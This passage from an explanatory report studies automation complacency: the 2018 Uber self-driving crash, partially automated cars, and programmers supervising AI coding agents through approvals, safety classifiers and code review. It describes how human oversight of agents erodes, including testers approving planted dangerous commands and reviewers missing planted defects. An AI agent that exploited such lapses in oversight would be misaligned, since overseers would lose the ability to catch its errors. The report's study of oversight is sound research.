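Feedback could explain the difference. In the 1993 experiment, a gauge reset itself after ten seconds with no message about the miss, so participants never learned of most of the failures they had overlooked. In AutoCAMS, the alarm light stays red after a wrong repair, so students who follow a wrong diagnosis soon find out that it was wrong. If this explanation is right, performance improves after the first failure only when people discover that the automation has failed. When an aid's errors stay hidden, people could do as badly on later failures as on the first. Nobody has tested this directly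 by varying the feedback in one simulator, and the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, the 1993 failures were omissions, which people have to find without any prompt to look.

The same reasoning suggests training operators by planting wrong diagnoses in practice sessions and making sure trainees discover them, so that the first failure they meet does no damage. In AutoCAMS this worked better than a warning alone, since all the students had been told that the aid could be wrong and that they must check it. But Bahner and her colleagues found incomplete checking even after such training, and 2 of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure still followed the second wrong diagnosis. The benefit also lasted through sessions of two hours at most, whereas an operator may work with a good aid for months between failures. Airlines already bring pilots back to the simulator at regular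 intervals and could easily add planted automation failures to those sessions.

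## Supervising a car that drives itself

Even the most automated of the space-station aids needed a person's approval before acting, but a self-driving car acts without it. If the car makes a driving error, it can cause an accident unless the person in the driver's seat notices the error, understands it and takes over. That person may have only a few seconds to do so.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

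### What the car sensed and did

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own driving system. One operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle would. It did not predict in either case that she would walk into the car's path. Uber also had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although its operators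 routinely encountered them.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system detected her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it determined that this was no longer possible and that a collision was imminent.

Uber had limited the system's braking to 0.71 g, although the car could average 0.92 g on that road, and had limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber included this pause to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, but the operator received no alert when it began. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after the pause, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds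 before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

| Stage | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Radar and lidar (a laser sensor) detected the woman more than 5 seconds before impact |
| Information analysis | The system mislabelled her, discarded her track and predicted the wrong path |
| Decision and action selection | It planned to steer around her, then held off braking and ruled out an emergency stop |
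| Action implementation | The car carried out these decisions as designed |

The errors arose in analysis and decision. They were so dangerous because the machinery that carried out the decisions worked properly, as it had on the Royal Majesty.

When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the woman and moving at 43 mph. Stopping in that distance required steady braking at 0.86 g, which was possible on that road but exceeded Uber's limit. Even if the system had braked within its limits without the pause, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking could build up only slowly. Uber later removed the pause and quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up. With that rate and the same maximum braking, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

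The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber switched it off during self-driving because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in the UK, the factory system also either avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system reacted only 0.2 seconds before the point at which Uber's system had recognised the emergency, so much of its advantage probably came from being free to brake hard.

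### Where the operator was looking

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. For 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds.

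Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact. She looked up with about 1 second left, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log shows no interaction near the time of the crash.

The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". This case avoids the circular reasoning that Flach and Dekker warned about because there was a standard to judge her by. Uber's rules required operators to watch the road and banned phones, and the camera recorded her falling short of that standard long before anything went wrong.

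Showing that the automation caused the distraction is harder, since people also use phones when they drive by hand. But a driver who is steering has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least every 3 seconds, according to research cited in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014). Hardly anyone could look away for 26.5 seconds while steering. The automation at least made it possible for her to do so, and she had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

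The board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and having no adequate measures against complacency. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

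About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, a competitor affiliated with General Motors, used two. Uber's second person had mainly recorded events on a laptop, and Skitka's pairs of students were no better than individuals at noticing events their aid had missed, so a second person might not have seen the pedestrian in time. But the operator would probably not have watched television for 39 minutes with a colleague in the car.

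### How long a takeover takes

The car's records contain two measurements of how fast this operator responded. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. In the emergency, she braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up, although the impact may have prompted her to brake.

At 44 mph the car covers about 65 feet per second, and braking at 0.92 g, it needs about 70 feet to stop. Each second of delay therefore adds almost as much distance as the braking itself. The table shows what would have happened if she had begun to respond at different moments and then braked as hard as the road allowed.

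| Response begins | Distance to the woman | Braking 1.7 seconds later | Braking 3 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar detects her | 350 feet | Stops 170 feet short | Stops 86 feet short |
| 3.9 seconds before, when the car leaves a curve | 243 feet | Stops 63 feet short | Hits her at 24 mph |
| 2.5 seconds before, when Volvo's system would have sounded a warning | 157 feet | Hits her at 25 mph | Hits her at 44 mph |
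| 1.2 seconds before, when Uber's system recognises the emergency | 73 feet | Hits her before braking | Hits her before braking |

If Uber's system had alerted the operator when it detected the emergency, she would have had too little time to stop at either response speed. To stop in time, she had to notice the pedestrian herself before the system detected the danger. An alert that depends on the system's analysis can't replace monitoring when that analysis fails.

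These calculations are simplified. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, which would make the results worse. But a slower car would give the pedestrian more time to walk clear, and the operator might also have steered around her.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds after it left the curve. On the figures above, the limit is nearer 2.7 seconds. The board seems to have taken the time to impact and subtracted the roughly 2 seconds the car needs to stop, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. The estimate is therefore cautious, and the conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have had time to respond looks sound.

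Visibility is a little less certain. A police officer driving the same car towards a colleague with a bicycle could see her from 637 feet away, but the officer was going 5 mph and knew where to look.

A driver who sees someone in the road brakes, but even an attentive supervisor first has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. If the car normally slows for an obstacle at a gentle 0.3 g, then at 44 mph it would begin braking about 216 feet away. A supervisor who waits until then and sees that the car isn't braking has just over 2 seconds before even full braking is too late. That is enough time for someone who responds in 1.7 seconds but not for someone who needs 3.

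A simulator study suggests that many drivers intervene too late or not at all when the automation fails. In 1999, De Waard and three colleagues tested 20 drivers in a car that controlled itself on an automated highway. In the emergency condition, the automation failed and drivers had to take over speed control to avoid closing to within 0.1 metres of the vehicle ahead. Half of them did not respond. With 20 people, the true share could plausibly be from about 27 to 73 percent. Nobody was in real danger, and some drivers may have been watching but assumed that the car would correct itself. The result is still strong evidence that people may fail to intervene even when the need is obvious, because a gap of 0.1 metres would alarm almost any driver.

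### What drivers do in partly automated cars

Uber's car was a prototype with a paid supervisor. Cars sold to the public more often have partial automation, which the engineering body SAE International calls Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means the measure was higher with automation.

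| Measure | Difference | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side activities, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side activities, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The clearest result is that drivers look away from the road ahead more, just as people looked away from gauges more once a computer was monitoring the gauges. Some of this may be harmless or even useful, because the measure includes looks at the instrument panel, which a supervisor needs to check, and in some studies wider scanning from side to side. But looks at other places off the road also increased, by 0.40 standard deviations, and looks at the road and mirrors decreased.

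The evidence on side activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The overall increase comes mostly from three groups of drivers in simulators, where looking at a phone is not dangerous. On real roads the increase was small and not statistically significant. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that researchers had left some null results unpublished, which would exaggerate the effect. In the road studies, however, an experimenter usually rode in the car, which probably discouraged phone use. One of these studies found no overall increase in side activities with automation, but did find an increase among drivers who had experience with such systems. Short studies of new users could therefore miss a habit that takes months to develop.

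The workload result is surprising, because the car does much of the work. It also varied with how studies measured workload. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload with automation, physiological measures showed no difference, and drivers' own ratings leaned towards less. In studies that gave drivers a second task both with and without automation, they rated driving by hand as clearly more demanding.

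De Winter and colleagues had found a much larger drop in self-rated workload with highly automated driving, from 43.5 percent of the maximum in manual driving to 22.7 percent. Drivers also completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a display in the car. But highly automated driving does not require the driver to watch the road all the time. Partial automation takes over the steering but still requires the driver to keep watching, so it makes sense that it saves less effort.

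Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look around because supervising bores them. They also found that workload doesn't fall, but the boredom explanation could still be right if looking around brings workload back to its usual level. Testing this would require measuring both workload and where drivers look, moment by moment.

De Winter and colleagues report that drivers who are motivated or instructed to look for objects can be more aware of their surroundings with automation than without it. Drivers' awareness gets worse when they take up tasks unrelated to driving.

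### Monitoring the driver

After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The chime's value depends heavily on how soon it sounds. The table applies different chime delays to the operator's final look at her phone.

| Chime sounds after | Time before impact | Time left to begin full braking |
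|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | None |

If she needed 1.7 seconds, a chime after 3 seconds would have left almost no time to spare, and a chime after 4 would have been too late. In 2013 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued guidelines that treat a single look away from the road of more than 2 seconds as a sign of a distracting task. A chime set to 2 seconds would sound often, and drivers might learn to ignore it, as people do with other frequent alarms.

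The report to the supervisor could matter more than the chime. With a 3-second limit, the system would have flagged this operator seven times in the three minutes before the crash, as well as for her 26.5-second look more than 20 minutes before it. An employer can act on such reports. A private owner has no supervisor, so the car would have to respond to repeated inattention, for example by turning off self-driving for the rest of the trip.

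A camera can show where a driver is looking but not whether the driver is ready to act. Louw, Merat and Jamson (2014), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, note that researchers who want drivers kept "in the loop" disagree about what the loop is. It could mean paying attention to the driving or physically controlling the car. A driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else, much as the AutoCAMS students opened the right readings without taking them in. A driver can also keep a hand on the wheel while reading a message. Some cars check for that hand with a sensor that measures force on the steering wheel, which shows even less about attention than a camera does.

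Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road and to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Holding this position shortens the time it takes to act, but it doesn't help an operator who hasn't seen the hazard. A better test of readiness would measure responses, for instance by occasionally asking the operator to confirm something about the traffic ahead. Such a test would need careful design, because a question at the wrong moment would distract the operator.

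The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to crashes of partly automated cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, and before the one in Tempe, it recommended that six manufacturers find more effective ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and alert them when they are not. By late 2019, most had replied that they had plans or work in progress.

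The NTSB can only make recommendations, while NHTSA can set binding standards. At the time of the Tempe report, NHTSA had no standards for automated driving systems and only encouraged developers to consider whether monitoring the driver was reasonable and appropriate. The NTSB thought this guidance made a weak case for monitoring. It urged NHTSA to require a safety report from every company testing cars with these systems on public roads, and to check whether each company monitored its operators adequately. Reporting was voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted reports, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

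## Programmers supervising AI coding agents

A driver supervising an automated car may have two seconds to catch its mistake. Programmers supervising AI coding agents can usually take as long as they like to check the work and can undo most errors afterwards, but an agent can produce more in a day than they have time to read.

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The agent reads the files that handle payment (information acquisition). It concludes that the program subtracts the discount after adding tax (information analysis), plans to swap the two steps (decision), then edits the file and runs the tests (action implementation). If a test fails, the agent reads the error message and starts again, so it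 may go through all four stages many times.

The programmer can approve or refuse each action beforehand, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished change. Approving each action can stop a command that would delete a database, but it does little against a wrong diagnosis. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a discount rule may make thirty edits that each look harmless. That kind of error is easier to catch in the finished change.

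### Approving each action

Much of the data on users comes from Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic says its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that by default the agent asked permission before writing any file or running any command. This is level five on the ten-point scale, where the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves.

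Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests to run commands. A programmer who read every command carefully would also approve 97 percent if that share were sensible, so the figure alone doesn't show complacency. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, found that developers begin oversight as early as configuration and planning. Some may treat approving the plan as the main check and approving individual commands as a formality.

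A better test is whether people refuse a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request partway through each session with such a command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

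These commands did need checking, but the approvals don't show whether testers failed to read them or read them and missed the danger, and only the first would be monitoring too little. The drop from 17 to 5 percent suggests less checking, since people are unlikely to forget during a session what a dangerous command looks like. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest. Most testers also approved the command even early on, so habit formed during the session explains only a small part of the misses. And they were working in a test environment, where a bad command could not harm their own projects.

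Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change. Since August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have by default left approval to a classifier, a separate automated check that blocks risky commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped very few more of these commands, at least with these testers.

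Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. A programmer who turns them off while working on a disposable copy of a project, then reads the result, still checks the work, but later. Turning them off on a live payment system without reading the result falls short of almost any standard of supervision.

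### Watching and interrupting

People let the agent run more freely as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

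This is plausible, and it would not be complacency if the new strategy catches what matters, but the evidence for it is weak. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight, and there may be no rise per action. Suppose a new user interrupts 5 of every 100 turns, with 10 actions per turn, and an experienced user interrupts 9 of every 100 turns, with 30 actions per turn. The new user then interrupts once every 200 actions, and the experienced user about once every 330.

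Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons and found that in 32 percent of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experience may also explain only part of the difference between new and experienced users, because anyone who completes 750 sessions within a few months of signing up probably worked differently from the start.

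Interruptions show that a programmer was watching the agent, but their absence doesn't show whether the programmer was paying attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to, though he reviews work more closely when it affects other teams. The 1993 volunteers also had other tasks competing for their attention when they missed faults. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time for attention to drift, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

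### Reviewing the finished change

Dissanayake and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on whether programmers catch errors in an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people each used an agent for six short Python programming tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed them but contained a planted defect. One of these silent defects was a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The experimenters had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

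Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. The record of their actions shows how far they got each time.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked a relevant requirement, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
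| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The failures in the first two rows, 29 of the 43, are the most likely to reflect complacency. But some of those programmers may not have known what to test. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The five who had the evidence in front of them resemble the space-station students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

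Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79 percent of the tasks where they left the defect in place. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The difference in checking time was smaller than this, because the 10.8 minutes include time spent fixing the defect.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive, since the second figure comes from six people. If vigilance had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to the roughly 40 percent seen when the silent defect came before the visible failure. It fell to 9 percent, so chance or harder tasks probably played a part. Feedback after the first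 three tasks may have helped more. Success rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, mainly because people aimed their checks better and understood the results, though practice could also explain the rise.

A person can also miss an error while checking as hard as they can. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that tests whether the function's output is right. The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.6, and were equally confident about both. Judging the assertions was their only task, so the misses probably reflect how hard the judgment is. A bug in approved code is therefore not enough to show that the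 reviewer was complacent.

### A company that doubled its output

At work, programmers usually submit a finished change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 output per active developer had reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level, and the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

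The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
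| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but reviewers with twice the load probably read less of each change. The company fell far short of a standard of having a person examine every change. Much of the shortfall came from the volume of work and from the company's decision to let software approve some changes, so not all of it can fairly be blamed on complacent reviewers.

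Merge rates stayed nearly flat, as did the rates at which merged changes were later undone, or reverted. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that review was adequate. A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the whole change, and fewer people were reading the code. A high merge rate may only mean that reviewers had become more lenient. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss defects and maintenance problems. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

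Automated review grew from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests, but it may be a poor substitute for human review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Computer prompts on mammograms can redirect attention similarly.

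Evidence from other companies and projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect differences between the contributors who use AI and those who don't, more than how reviewers treat AI-assisted code. Among people who ran many agents, the rate of human review in repositories active throughout fell to about 40 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent before such agents existed.

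*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code. These findings are compatible if reviewers skip many AI changes and work harder on the rest. The counts don't show whether the skipped changes needed a reviewer, since a spelling correction and a new payment system each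 count as one pull request.

Reviewers don't seem to trust AI code blindly either. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-authored changes less than human ones, but respondents reported much the same checks for both. As with the military aviators, stated trust may be only weakly related to behavior.

### What is new about supervising an agent

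Unlike an engine monitor, which produces the same few signals every day, a coding agent writes something different each time. Its prose is fluent and its code is tidy, and wrong output can look as polished as right output. Kaufman and colleagues came closest to testing whether this polish matters. Poor explanations raised programmers' confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no explanation, and programmers' judgments were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones. But both kinds of explanation were fluent and differed in accuracy, so the effect of fluency itself is still untested.

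Checking generated code also takes more work than reading a gauge. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased programmers' workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or the programmers' experience. It attributes this to programmers still having to understand the code while also managing the assistant and comparing its answers with their own understanding. In an interview for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a practitioner who felt accountable for the result described having to go through it line by line. One of Dissanayake's participants accepted generated code because reproducing the work would have taken too long. These results support the claim that verification takes a lot of time and effort, but they don't establish how often it takes as long as writing the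 code. That would require timing comparable programmers on both tasks. Doctors face a similar burden when they check a language model's diagnosis.

An agent's reliability also changes with the task and with each new model. The 1993 volunteers caught more failures when their monitor's reliability varied, so variation might help programmers too, provided they notice it. They could just as easily trust an agent on hard tasks because it did well on easy ones, or keep checking for a fault that a new model no longer makes. A study by He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models on output from the general growth in AI use. In Anthropic's data, the longest unattended turns lengthened smoothly across releases instead of jumping with each one, which suggests that users adjust gradually. But turn length doesn't measure checking. A direct test would be to plant the same defects before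 and after a release and record what programmers examine.

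## What the cases share and where they differ

The programmers who left faulty code in place and the volunteers who missed faulty engine gauges could all have found the evidence they needed. The same is true of most failures in the table, which lists one experiment or accident from each of the eight cases.

| Case | Stages automated | Reliability | What failed | Record of monitoring | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
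| Engine gauges | All four | 87.5 or 56 percent of faults | Monitor missed a fault | None in 1993, eye tracking in Toronto | People caught 33 percent of missed faults with a constant monitor, 82 percent with a varying one |
| Headset arrows | Acquisition | 83 percent | Arrow led to a look-alike | Response times only | Correct answers fell from about 65 to 13 percent |
| Cockpit warnings | Analysis and decision | 88 of 100 events | Aid did not announce an event | None | Events caught fell from 97 to 59 percent |
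| Mammograms | Analysis | Depends on the cases chosen | AI left a cancer unmarked | Eye tracking | Cancers found fell from 71 to 39 percent |
| Aircraft icing | Analysis, with or without decision | 70 percent | Display was wrong about the ice or the response | None | Stalls rose from 30 to 89 percent |
| Space station | Analysis, up to implementation | 18 of 19 faults | Aid named the wrong fault | Log of readings opened | Wrong diagnoses rose from 7 to 43 percent |
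| Self-driving car | All four | Unknown | System mispredicted a pedestrian's path | Camera facing the operator | One death |
| Coding agent | All four | 2 of 6 tasks | Code passed its tests but had a defect | Log of actions | People left 43 of 71 defects in place |

In each of the five studies that compared people with and without an aid, people did 32 to 59 percentage points worse with a wrong aid than with none. The size of the drop doesn't follow the order of the stages. Performance fell by 52 points with an arrow that only showed people where to look, and by 36 with the space-station aids, one of which carried out whole repairs. But the tasks differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence against an effect of stage. For instance, the arrow pointed to a convincing look-alike, and the space-station experimenters told people to check every diagnosis.

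Poor monitoring explains only part of the loss in performance. Of the 18 students in the space-station study who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed. Some programmers produced evidence of a defect without recognising it.

Reliability also makes the cases harder to compare. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information as automation becomes more reliable. The Toronto gauges and the targeting aid fit this description, but the original 1993 results do not. To find out whether the stage of automation matters, researchers have to keep the task and reliability the same and change only what the aid does.

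### Eighteen experiments on one scale

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each tested at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance when it worked and worsen performance when it failed. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, once from least to most automated and once from worst to best result. Two conditions tied on results unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

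Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high degrees of automation, which makes three pairs. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition does better in every pair, and −1 if it always does worse. If medium does best and low does worst, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or +.33. If low and medium tie and high does better than both, only two of the three pairs have different results, and the version of tau that allows for ties gives 2/√(3 × 2), or +.82.

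| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.24 |

The routine result is well supported, since 12 of the 16 experiments found effects in the same direction and only one found the opposite. The return-to-manual result is statistically significant (p = .03) but is based on nine experiments, five of them clearly negative.

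The workload result is weaker than it looks. Onnasch and her colleagues report a p-value of .056, but their t statistic, −1.28 from 12 experiments, corresponds to about .11. In two of the experiments, workload rose sharply with more automation.

The meta-analysis based its situation-awareness figure partly on experiments that directly tested what people knew about the system, but it also counted errors of omission and commission as signs of lost awareness. Using lost awareness to explain those errors is the circular reasoning that John Flach warned about.

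Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. An experiment with two conditions and one significant difference gets a tau of +1 or −1, whether the difference is half a second or half a minute. The averages therefore show how consistently increasing automation helps or hurts, but not by how much.

### Does harm grow once automation selects actions?

Onnasch and her colleagues then looked at the six experiments that compared aids that analyze information with aids that help select an action. In these experiments, average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, both stronger than across all the experiments. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation takes over part of choosing an action. They attribute this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they work out an action for themselves.

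The −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no return-to-manual value in the published table. The two are the 2012 space-station experiment (−.82) and one from 2011 (−1). Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Onnasch wrote both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Without these two, the average return-to-manual value weakens from −.34 to about −.17 across the remaining seven experiments and is no longer statistically significant (one-tailed p of about .14). The general return-to-manual result therefore depends heavily on experiments from the same laboratory.

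The 2012 experiment also doesn't support the proposed line between diagnosis and advice. The group given only a diagnosis and the group given a diagnosis and advice both controlled the equipment well by hand afterwards. Only the group with full support did worse, which suggests that missed practice at doing the task mattered more than missed practice at choosing what to do.

Return-to-manual performance does not measure the effect of wrong advice, but other experiments do. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues all found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, although Rovira's team found this only with the more reliable aid. The published table includes these experiments' results only for periods when the automation worked, so their results on failure did not contribute to the −.90. However, McGuirl and Sarter did not reproduce the difference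 in their icing experiment, and students in the space-station simulator followed a wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three aids. Wrong recommendations are probably more dangerous than wrong information in some tasks, but there is too little evidence for a general rule about where the danger begins.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the experiments tested anyone else. One of these tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. The controllers tested by Metzger and Parasuraman were the only non-students with a return-to-manual score, and it showed no effect of the degree of automation, so the experiments provide very little evidence for or against such an effect in professionals.

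In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures for the system that relieves excess pressure, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation from a computerised procedure system. Crews had better situation awareness at higher degrees of automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts worse. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

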